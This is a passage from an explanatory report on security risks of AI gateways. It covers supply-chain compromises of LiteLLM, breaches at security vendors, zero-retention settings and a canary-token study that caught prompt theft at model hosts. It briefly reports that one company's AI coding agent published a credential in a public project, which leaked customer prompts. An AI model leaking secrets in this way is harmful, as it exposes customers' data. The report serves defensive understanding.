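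Comparing packages with their source is effective but uncommon. After the March attack, LiteLLM did it for 20 earlier packages and 20 Docker images, all of which matched. The comparison prevents infection only if someone makes it before customers install the package. Trusted Publishers partly helps by attaching a signed record of where a package came from, so users can notice when one didn't come from the project's usual release process. The direct uploads in March would have failed such a check if LiteLLM had already been publishing these records. In October, checking origin alone would have found nothing wrong, because the malware did come from LiteLLM's release system.

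Waiting a few days before installing new releases is the simplest protection for customers. PyPI stopped downloads of the malicious releases within 2 hours and 32 minutes in March, and within about an hour and three quarters in October. But waiting also delays security fixes. For the LiteLLM database flaw that attackers exploited in April, a company that waited three days would still have received the fix before the first recorded attack, but another flaw might leave less time. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

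Waiting depends on someone examining new packages soon after they appear, though it doesn't have to be the company that waits. McMahon found the March malware only because a plugin had installed it that morning, which raises the concern that if everybody waits, nobody will be the first to notice a malicious package. PyPI's answer is that researchers regularly scan new packages. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but that took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the LiteLLM quarantine.

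A project can also reduce its exposure by using fewer suppliers. In May, attackers published a malicious version of a package made by the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) explained that the gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package.

Neither attack would have got as far if a supplier had revoked one credential in time. CloudSEK described the March chain as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep", in a comment quoted by Open Source For You. In October, the credential was a master key that LiteLLM had known about for more than four months. A gateway's customers can't revoke a supplier's keys or find out that they have leaked, but they can decide how quickly the supplier's new code reaches the server that holds their own keys.

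## What breaches of security vendors show

A company that doubts it can keep a gateway patched may prefer to buy one from a security vendor. The vendor has specialists on duty at night and sees attacks on thousands of customers. But an intruder who breaches the vendor may also get into its customers' systems. In past breaches, the number of customers affected has depended heavily on the kind of access customers had given the vendor.

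### Five suppliers and what intruders took

RSA, Okta and F5 sell security products. SolarWinds makes network management software and Salesloft makes software for sales teams, but security companies were among the victims of both breaches.

| Supplier | What the intruder gained | Way in | Customers reached | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Secrets behind customers' login codes | Phishing email | One confirmed attack, on Lockheed Martin; millions of login devices in doubt | RSA noticed during the attack, but too late to stop the theft |
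| SolarWinds, 2020 | Control of a trusted update | Never established | Up to 18,000 installed it; intruders went further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | About 15 months |
| Okta, 2023 | Customers' support files | Password saved in an employee's personal Google account | 134, including five whose sessions the intruder took over | Almost three weeks |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens for customers' data at other firms | Salesloft's GitHub account | More than 700 | About five months |
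| F5, 2025 | Source code and undisclosed flaws | F5's own software, left exposed, according to Bloomberg | Configuration files of a "small percentage" | At least a year |

RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new login code every minute. Each computes its codes from a secret value, and RSA kept records of those values. After attackers stole data from RSA in March 2011, the company assured customers that the data would not allow a direct attack on them. In June, it confirmed that attackers had used the data against Lockheed Martin, a defence company, and offered to replace tokens. Customers could not change the secret inside a token themselves. A company whose gateway vendor holds its provider keys is better off because it can revoke a stolen key in minutes, but only if the vendor promptly tells it about the theft.

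The SolarWinds intruders planted a program on the server that built Orion, the company's network-management product, and during each build it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature proved only that the update came from SolarWinds, not that it was safe. LiteLLM's own release system likewise signed the malicious version 1.107.0 during the company's second compromise, in October 2026. The SolarWinds intruders were selective, and most of the companies that installed the update saw no further activity. FireEye, a security company, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after noticing somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

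Okta runs sign-in pages for other companies. Its support staff often asked customers for recordings of browser sessions to troubleshoot technical problems. These recordings can contain session tokens, which let anyone who has them act as the signed-in user. 1Password, a customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September 2023, the day after an intruder got into Okta's support system, and BeyondTrust did so three days later. Okta didn't find the intruder's downloads until mid-October, because the system logged them under a different type of entry from the one investigators were searching.

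Cloudflare was one of the five customers whose sessions the intruder took over. It replaced most of the credentials it had lost but missed one token and three service-account passwords, and in November an intruder used them to enter its internal wiki and bug database. A gateway customer takes a similar risk when it sends the vendor a debugging log, which may contain prompts and keys.

Drift, a chat tool owned by Salesloft, passed sales enquiries into its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. It held a token for each of those accounts. Intruders who had first entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025 reached the tokens and used them in August to copy the customers' data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly report on data breaches, notes that the theft involved two suppliers, since the intruders stole the tokens from one and the data from the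 other. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the intruders then ran automated scanners over the data to find more keys and tokens.

Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Tenable were among the victims. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them. Okta escaped because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, so the stolen token was useless elsewhere. Companies can protect credentials in an agent's tool gateway the same way when the service behind the tool lets them restrict addresses.

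### F5 and the value of source code

F5's main product line, BIG-IP, distributes incoming traffic across a company's servers. It can also decrypt the traffic and control who may sign in. A company's AI gateway may well sit behind a BIG-IP device, in which case prompts can be readable on that device too.

According to Claims Journal (2025), F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that intruders had entered its systems. They had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code, details of flaws that F5 was still working on, and some customers' configuration files. The files came from an internal knowledge system, and F5 says in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* that it has no evidence of access to its support-case or customer-relations systems. Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* reports that outside reviewers found no sign that the intruders had altered the source code or the release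 process, as attackers did at SolarWinds.

Stolen source code helps an attacker find flaws faster, though it doesn't directly open any customer's network. Stolen notes on unfixed flaws spare the attacker the search. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, warn that such thefts from technology companies could supply attackers with new flaws for years. The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025) reports that CISA said the F5 theft gave the intruders "a technical advantage" and ordered federal agencies to list their F5 products, check whether the administration pages were reachable from the internet, and install the updates by 22 October, one week after the public announcement.

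F5's updates fixed 27 high-severity flaws and 17 less severe ones, according to heise online's *Data theft at network provider F5*. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* found more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which competes with F5. The number measures how widely companies use the product, not how many of them intruders entered.

F5 first described one of the flaws from October as a way to crash its sign-in product. In March 2026, it reclassified the flaw as one that lets an attacker run programs on the device, and confirmed that attackers were exploiting it, according to heise online's *Update now! Attacks on F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager observed* (2026). Attackers could therefore take over devices at companies that had postponed the update because they could tolerate an occasional crash. Nobody has shown that the attackers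 learned of the flaw from the stolen files. They could also have found it by comparing the old and new versions of the software, as attackers often do.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the intruders, whom investigators linked to China, had been in F5's network for at least 12 months and may have installed a backdoor called Brickstorm on customers' systems. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) puts the start earlier. Such a long stay makes it hard to establish what an intruder read. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Brickstorm has gone undetected for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90. When such a company finds the backdoor, its records of the break-in are already gone.

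### Harm from an update without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection rules to customers of Falcon, its program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Falcon expected 20 values in one part of the rules but tried to read a 21st, which was outside the available memory, and this crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

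Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would encounter any problems first. This did not protect them, because the setting applied to the program but not to its rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. The company now releases rule files in stages and gives customers some control over when they receive them.

Products that inspect prompts also need frequent new rules, since people keep inventing new ways to manipulate models. A company that waits three days before installing a new gateway package should check whether the same delay applies to the filter's rules. A bad rule at a hosted gateway would be easier to repair than the Falcon file, because the vendor could fix it centrally without anyone visiting a laptop, but every customer's AI applications might stop working until then. In November 2025, an oversized configuration file disrupted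 Cloudflare's network for about three hours and made ChatGPT and many other services unreachable for some users.

Since its breach, F5 has run CrowdStrike's monitoring program on BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network, and it offers the same protection to customers. This addresses a weakness of such devices, few of which can run software that detects intruders. It also adds a second supplier whose updates can stop the device.

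### How often attackers use flaws in security products

Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. Of these, 21 (23%) were in security and networking products, making up about half of the 43 zero-days in products sold mainly to organisations. Fourteen of the 90 affected edge devices, which sit where a company's network meets the internet. The researchers believe the true number was higher, because intruders on these devices are hard to detect.

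Two other annual reports cover incidents more broadly, and security products are less prominent in them.

| Source | What it counts | Security and network products |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 | 21 flaws, or 23% |
| Verizon | Breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025, in which the type of equipment was known | Network devices, including firewalls, in 5% |
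| Mandiant | Break-ins it investigated in 2025 | None among the three most exploited flaws, which were in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft SharePoint software |

Verizon puts the comparable figure for the previous year at 1.5%. The previous edition reported 0.3%, but Verizon has since moved some remote-access cases from the server category to the network category. Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for network equipment, also attributes part of the latest rise to that change. Verizon still considers the rise significant.

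Software flaws in general have become the most common way for attackers to break in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that they were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Mandiant's figure for its own cases is 32%.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer security equipment. A firewall or remote-access server, unlike a payroll database, has to accept connections from strangers. According to Mandiant, these devices also inspect data entering and leaving a network, run for long periods without a restart and often miss routine patches. One espionage group used the traffic-recording function built into network devices to collect passwords and other sensitive data. Another exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three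 months, then took working credentials from the device's configuration files.

An intruder with administrator access to an AI gateway could do something similar by turning on prompt storage, which LiteLLM leaves off by default. The intruder would not need to install anything, so a search for malware might find nothing.

These figures can't show that security products are worse made than other software. Microsoft accounted for 25 of the 90 zero-days, more than all security and networking products together, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. But Windows runs on over a billion devices, and nobody has published a count of exploited flaws per installation for either group. Security products also face the internet, so attackers try them more often, and after an attack researchers examine them closely and find more flaws. Both raise the count, while poor monitoring on the devices lowers it. Google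 owns Mandiant, so the zero-day review and Mandiant's report are not fully independent of each other.

Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, said at a conference in 2026 that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the previous year were on devices at the edge of its network, according to Eclypsium. That share is striking because a bank has far fewer of these devices than laptops, but it comes from one company and depends on which flaws the bank rated critical.

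Charrier and colleagues found that many of these products failed to check their input or did not fully check what a user was allowed to do. LiteLLM's database and permission flaws in 2026 were of the same kinds. Buying from an established security company does not by itself protect a customer from such mistakes. Researchers have also found broken sign-in checks in cloud access brokers.

Verizon's most quoted figure on suppliers is that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30%. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) presents this as growth in supply-chain breaches, but the count includes cases where an attacker exploited a flaw in a product that the victim ran itself. A break-in through an unpatched copy of LiteLLM would therefore count even if nobody had attacked LiteLLM's developers. Mandiant uses a narrower category, in which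 an attacker gets into one organisation and uses that access to reach others. This category accounted for 5% of the break-ins whose starting point was known. It is a better guide to how often a supplier's own breach spreads to its customers, though Mandiant sees only the organisations that call it in.

### Security companies buy AI gateways

Established security companies have bought many of the start-ups that inspect AI traffic.

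| Buyer | Company bought | Announced | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Monitoring of employees' and applications' use of AI |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | Monitoring and control of AI use |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Filters for prompts and replies |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Detection of prompt injection |
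| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | Checks on prompts, replies and agents |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | April 2026 | AI gateway |

Portkey is the clearest case of a gateway changing hands. It was already handling trillions of tokens a month when Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced the acquisition. When the purchase closed in May, Palo Alto Networks (2026) promoted the AI gateway as a company's "central nervous system" for AI, which also fairly describes what an intruder would gain. Palo Alto Networks had earlier bought Protect AI, which looks for security problems in AI models and applications.

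F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI on 11 September 2025, about a month after discovering the intruders and a month before telling the public. The US Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September. A company choosing a prompt filter that month could not have taken the breach into account, however carefully it questioned the vendor. There is no public evidence that the intruders reached CalypsoAI's systems.

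A purchase like this may not increase the number of companies a customer has to trust. If the customer already uses Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, a gateway from the same vendor means one contract and one set of administrators, and the customer may be able to avoid decrypting the same traffic twice, as the NSA advised. But a single breach of the vendor could then expose the customer's firewall settings, web traffic and prompts together. This is more likely if the vendor doesn't keep these services separate. For example, if the same administrator account can manage all of them, an intruder needs to steal only one password.

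### Why a specialist may still be safer

The best argument for vendors is that most companies patch slowly. Verizon looked at flaws that CISA had listed as exploited and that scanners had found at more than 13,000 organisations. The organisations had completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. In Verizon's report from the year before, companies had fully patched barely half of the zero-days in edge devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

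A vendor that hosts the gateway can patch it for every customer at once, as Zscaler did with its sign-in fault. This would have helped greatly with the LiteLLM database flaw, which an attacker exploited less than a week after the first notice. A vendor that only supplies the software has to rely on customers to install updates. F5's customers therefore faced the patching delays that Verizon measured.

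Specialists may also be better at noticing intruders. FireEye found the SolarWinds operation after thousands of other organisations, including US government agencies, had missed it, and two companies that sell access-security products, 1Password and BeyondTrust, alerted Okta to its breach. But Okta is a specialist too, and F5 went at least a year without noticing its intruders. The median time to detection in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. The comparison is unfair to F5, because long break-ins make the news, while a vendor that catches an intruder on the second day may never have to announce it.

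Verizon examined data from inside third-party suppliers' cloud accounts and found that weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months to fix. Missing patches are a different problem, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 43 days. But it gives little reason to assume that suppliers secure their systems better than their customers do.

For a single customer, the vendor's chance of a breach matters only in combination with the share of customers that the breach reaches. Call the yearly chance of a breach at the vendor v, the share of customers reached s, and the chance of running the gateway safely enough on one's own p, measured as the yearly risk of a breach. The customer can still lose its own login to the vendor's service, which adds a remaining risk, r. Hosting with the vendor is then safer when:

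v × s + r < p

Suppose the vendor has a 10% chance of a breach each year, the remaining risk is 0.5%, and the customer's own gateway would have a 2% chance of a breach.

| Share of customers reached | Customer's yearly risk with the vendor | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | Vendor |
| 15% | 2.0% | Equal |
| 100% | 10.5% | Own gateway |

These inputs are invented, but the range of shares is realistic. The Okta intruder took files belonging to fewer than 1% of its customers, while the CrowdStrike file went to every Windows computer that was online and running a recent enough version of Falcon. A vendor that encrypts each customer's keys separately and releases updates in stages keeps the share of customers affected low, even if an intruder gets in. Customers can ask about both practices before they sign, but they have no good way to estimate the chance of a breach.

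The share also varies by customer. The SolarWinds intruders could have entered thousands of networks and chose those of government agencies and technology companies. A defence contractor should assume that an intruder who can reach any of a vendor's customers will enter its network, which puts it close to the bottom row. A chain of garden centres is probably nearer the top row.

A sound comparison would follow two groups of similar companies for several years, one using vendor-hosted gateways and the other running their own. Researchers would count every breach in both groups, including those that began at a vendor, and record what each exposed and how long it lasted. They would have to start from a list of companies, because lists of incidents leave out gateways that nobody breached. The study would also need to be long and cover many vendors. If a vendor has a 10% chance of a breach each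 year, there is a 73% chance that none occurs in three years, so a three-year study of its customers would probably make hosting look safer than it is.

Insurers come closest to having such data, since they know which products their customers use and which customers make claims. The cyber insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that policyholders with internet-exposed Cisco ASA firewalls had been nearly five times as likely to make a claim in the previous year as those without. The firewalls may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that own them may be larger or run older networks. No insurer appears to have published a similar comparison for AI gateways.

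## Stored prompts and the limits of promises not to keep them

Whether a company runs its own gateway or rents one, most of its prompts go to machines owned by someone else. The company that runs the model has to read a prompt to answer it, other companies on the way may read it too, and any of them can keep a copy. Many offer zero data retention, a promise not to store the content of a request after answering it. Customers can easily mistake this for a promise that nobody else will see the prompt. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore published a large test of what happens to prompts in practice.

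### Where copies of a prompt arise

Once a coding agent reads a database password from a configuration file, every later request in the session includes it. The password may end up in any of these places.

| Place | Why someone keeps a copy | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Audits and investigations | The company, or the vendor that hosts the gateway |
| Cache of earlier replies | To answer a repeated question without paying for the model again | The same |
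| Debugging trace, a detailed record of each step | To find out why requests are slow or failing | The engineers who switched it on, if they remember |
| Outside analytics service | Charts, searches and quality checks | The analytics company |
| Next router | Fault-finding and abuse checks | The router's operator |
| Model host | Abuse checks, testing or training | The host, and any company to which it forwards requests |

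A model host runs AI models, often ones that other companies made, and sells access to them. The people whose words it stores may never have heard of it. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports an incident at the host Fireworks AI that exposed conversations from the AI assistant in Notion, a program for notes and documents. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a leak at the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents.

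An ordinary web server's log has one line per request, usually with the visitor's network address, the time, the page and whether the request succeeded. A log of an agent's requests contains the material the agent is working on. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that strangers found and added to directories of free AI services. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent the conversation so far, a listing of the developer's files, the folders in use and a list of every tool the agent could run on the developer's machine.

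These logs also contain many copies of the same text. Suppose each step of a session adds 2,000 tokens and the agent resends the whole conversation with every request. After 50 steps, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the 50 requests together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. A password that first appears in the third request is also in every later one, so the logs hold 48 copies of it.

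This matters even when a host keeps very little. If it saves a random 1% of requests for testing, a question asked once has a 1% chance of being saved. The password, which appears in 48 requests, has a 38% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) of being saved at least once. Agents often shorten long conversations, which lowers the figure, but keeping only a small sample still protects agents' users much less than people who ask single questions.

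### What a zero-retention setting does

*OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, the hosted router, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. OpenRouter calls each provider's offer of a model an endpoint. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains three settings that limit which endpoints a request may reach.

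| Setting | Where OpenRouter sends the request | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training turned off in the account | Only to providers that do not train on customers' data | The provider may store the prompt for other reasons |
| Data collection set to "deny" (the default is "allow") | Only to providers that do not store data, by their stated policy | The provider may break its policy, or an intruder may read the prompt |
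| Zero data retention switched on | Only to endpoints listed as zero-retention | The same |

All three settings determine where a request goes but change nothing on the host's machines, so the customer has to trust that the router's list is right and that the host keeps its promises. As anoni.net points out, such a setting binds only the company that receives the request. If that company forwards the prompt to another, the second company has promised the customer nothing. The setting also doesn't affect copies in the customer's own gateway log or analytics service. A court can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete.

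Zero retention is still worth having when a host honours it, because an intruder then can't take old prompts. If a host keeps prompts for 30 days, an intruder can copy all of those, plus any that arrive before someone notices the break-in. With zero retention, the intruder gets only the new prompts.

| Time before anyone notices | Days of prompts exposed with a 30-day log | Days exposed with zero retention | Reduction |
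|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31 | 1 | 97% |
| 14 days | 44 | 14 | 68% |
| 122 days | 152 | 122 | 20% |

The second and third rows use the median detection times that Mandiant reported for all its 2025 cases and for espionage cases. The setting helps most against a thief who takes a file and leaves, and least against a spy who stays in the system.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder could read prompts without a stored copy. The intruder took control of one of the company's servers through a flaw in SGLang, a program for running models. On 8 November, they could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the conversations stored by its chat product. However, its logs contained two customers' access keys, so a host that doesn't store conversations can still leave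 secrets in its records.

### A different secret in every prompt

Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company, and created Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing computer security. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore published the findings in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) on 19 November.

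According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the prompts carried canary tokens, including AWS keys, passwords for remote servers, web links and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos recorded every action. Each secret went into only one prompt, which was sent to only one provider.

Suppose the team sends a key through a router to a host with zero retention switched on, and someone tries the key three hours later. The key appeared only in that prompt, so someone must have read the prompt or a copy of it. The team can look up which model, router and privacy setting it used for that key.

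But this identifies only the route, and the router, the host or an undisclosed company between them could have leaked the secret. Faisal's claim that one use of a secret would reveal exactly which link in the chain had leaked it is therefore too strong. Comparing many secrets can narrow down the source. If secrets sent to one host leak whichever router carries them, and secrets that the same routers carry to other hosts do not, the leak is probably at that host.

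The team therefore also tried to map the routes, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, so the nested messages revealed the chain of systems.

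The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. Such a system may be harmless, such as a supplier the host uses to balance its traffic, but customers can't check the retention policy of a company they don't know about. While tracing the routes, the team also found a seller that secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt.

Using an AWS key found in a stranger's prompt is better evidence of misuse than opening a link, because nobody has an innocent reason to log in with the key. A model with web access may open a link to answer the prompt, and security software opens links to check for malware.

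### Three breached hosts

The study found that attackers had broken into at least three model hosts and were stealing prompts. The earliest break-in happened in mid-July. None of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them, and Dragos has not named them.

In the largest case, the team sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one host during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got all the requests from those periods and tested some of the keys within hours. The attacker then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, looking through the accounts for stored files and further secrets and trying to create new users and keys for Amazon's AI service, Bedrock. Faisal reports that someone first used one key the day after the team planted it, on 21 October, and was still using it three weeks later.

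Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the host. KBY Technologies adds that the theft may then have happened before the host applied any retention setting, in which case the setting could not have helped. This is plausible but unproven, because the attacker could have found the same keys in a log of all incoming requests, including rejected ones, if the host kept one. In that case, keeping no requests would have reduced the loss.

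In the other two break-ins, the attackers took some requests that the team had marked for zero retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote in a comment that KBY Technologies quotes. An intruder can copy a prompt while the host is processing it, so the thefts alone don't prove that the hosts broke their promise. The use of a key shows that someone obtained the prompt, but not whether they read it during processing or found it in storage.

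The same attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts, since someone used secrets from both together on a single rented server. But someone who bought stolen data from two thieves would have left the same trace. From 1 November this attacker also used ARTEX, the AI-driven intrusion program, but only to check that stolen keys still worked.

Real customers' prompts passed through the same hosts as Dragos's, and the attackers almost certainly copied them too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how many customer prompts they copied.

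As in the test of 428 routers, the count is a minimum, because a canary token reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. The count also can't be turned into a breach rate for hosts, because the two million prompts went to a much smaller number of companies, which Dragos did not choose at random.

### Readers who did not have to break in

Some of the other leaks came from a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller of the model. Sellers offered very low prices, turned on request logging and read what came in. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. Someone using a Mac in France took the passwords from two prompts, tried to log in by hand and tried several of the AWS keys.

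One of those keys had gone through a different router, which was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The Hacker News reports that the operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Even a customer who read that router's privacy policy carefully might not have known that strangers were reading the prompts. Dragos hasn't named the marketplace or linked it to OpenRouter.

The study also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links. From July to October, they visited the links in over half of the prompts the team sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The visits usually came two or three days after the request, according to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), so the model can't have been opening them to write its answer.

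The same visits followed prompts that the team had sent to American hosts offering the lab's models, so at least the links in those prompts had reached the lab. A customer who chose an American host to keep data out of China would not have kept all of it out.

Moore did not name the lab in the original article. A week later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. By then MiniMax had published its own explanation. According to anoni.net's summary, a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and switched this off on the routes it had confirmed. It also said it had found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third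 parties, apart from the visits to the links.

This explanation would account for many of the visits. It fits less well with the finding that someone using a different cloud service tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts to the lab's models. Even if MiniMax saved only links, some links need to be kept secret, because many companies share documents through links that give access to any person or system that opens them.

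In one case, somebody posted a secret link from a prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and The Hacker News concludes that the person was reading a saved copy of the whole prompt. But a saved copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax says its logs contained links. Either way, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

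American companies kept links too. One large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after the team sent a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to open a link once, but it could return months later only if it had saved the address.

### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers after its own investigations. OpenRouter had also stopped listing 125 endpoints as zero-retention, some because of the researchers' findings and others as a precaution, and had notified all potentially affected customers. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

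Neither company has named the three removed providers or the three breached hosts, and KBY Technologies notes that neither has said whether they are the same.

OpenRouter is adapting the canary method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will restore an endpoint's zero-retention status only after validation. Regular tests should catch careless or greedy hosts, but a dishonest host may learn to recognise test prompts.

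Rašić called the zero-retention flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", which is fair because OpenRouter had no regular test of its own to show whether hosts were keeping their promises. But Rašić was wrong to argue that there had been no security breach, only providers breaking their promises, since intruders did get into three hosts.

Several hosts have described what went wrong. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, collected the first three disclosures in the table below.

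| Company | What happened | Would zero retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A thief downloaded saved samples of prompts | Probably, if the samples left out zero-retention requests |
| Phala | An intruder on a server could read requests during processing, from 21 October to 8 November | No |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself | Only if MiniMax had also kept nothing |
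| MiniMax | Its security system saved and opened links from prompts | No, because it did so with zero-retention requests too |

Phala's dates overlap with the largest theft in the Dragos study, but that isn't enough to identify Phala as the host.

Prompts from Together AI's customers leaked without any intrusion into the servers that run its models. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts while testing its software and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The samples came from requests to three models, mainly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July. One of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for the repository in a public code project. Automated scanning found the credential and the company withdrew it, but someone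 had already used it to download the samples.

The thief searched the samples for credentials and tested the ones that turned up. Five were Dragos canaries, presumably from the July samples, since the study began that month. In late November, Together was still checking whether the thief had found any real credentials. It says it has no reason to believe that the samples spread further, and understands that they have been deleted.

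Together has since made zero retention the default for new accounts. Before that, customers had to know about the setting and turn it on. Defaults matter because a developer trying out a model for an afternoon is unlikely to read the retention settings first.

### What the findings mean for a company's gateway

The three breached companies were model hosts, so the study doesn't show how often attackers break into gateways, or that gateways are safe. If the attacker in October was copying requests as they arrived, the same technique would work on a gateway, which receives requests from everyone at the company that uses it.

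Even a company with a perfectly secure gateway would have lost its prompts if it had sent them to one of these hosts. How much it could lose depended on how its gateway routed requests. A gateway that sends everything to one provider adds only its own copy of the prompts to the provider's. One that picks the cheapest host for each request may use three hosts in a single session. Because each request repeats the conversation, the last host receives most of what the first two received, and a breach at any of the three could expose the database password.

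Dragos recommends choosing hosts by name, checking that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding marketplaces of resellers, and prefers a direct contract with a major provider to a chain of intermediaries. A company can avoid outside hosts by running a model on its own hardware. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own model makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

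A gateway makes much of this advice easier to follow. An administrator can limit the list of hosts once, instead of relying on 200 developers to each choose the right settings. The gateway can also record which host received each request. When Phala published its dates, a company with such records could have found every affected request in minutes, without having stored any prompts.

But those records wouldn't show what was in the requests. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed, and to search their prompts and the replies for keys, passwords and private links. A company that had stored its prompts could do that and replace only the secrets it found, while one that had stored nothing would have to replace every credential its agents might have read. Stored prompts make it easier to clean up after a breach at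 a host, but they also give an intruder more to steal from the gateway.

Companies can also plant their own canary tokens, as Dragos advises, and treat any use of one as an incident. A fake AWS key in a configuration file that agents often read would travel with their requests to every host they use. If someone tried the key, the company would know of a leak within minutes, possibly before the thief reached the real credentials. It would still have to find out whether the key had leaked from a host, a router, its own gateway or the developer's laptop.

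## Who else can read the traffic: employers, operators, courts and states

An employer, a gateway vendor or an investigator with a court order can read a gateway's traffic through access that already exists, often lawfully, whereas a thief has to break in first. Few people used to search months of messages because it took so long, but a model can now summarise a year of someone's prompts in minutes.

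### What prompts tell an employer

A web proxy's log might show that an employee visited a clinic's website at lunchtime, while a gateway's log might contain the employee's question about whether an antidepressant is safe during pregnancy. People also ask models to improve a CV, explain how much notice they have to give, or make an angry complaint about a manager polite. In that last case, the gateway receives both versions, so its stored prompts include words the employee chose not to send and that an email archive would therefore lack.

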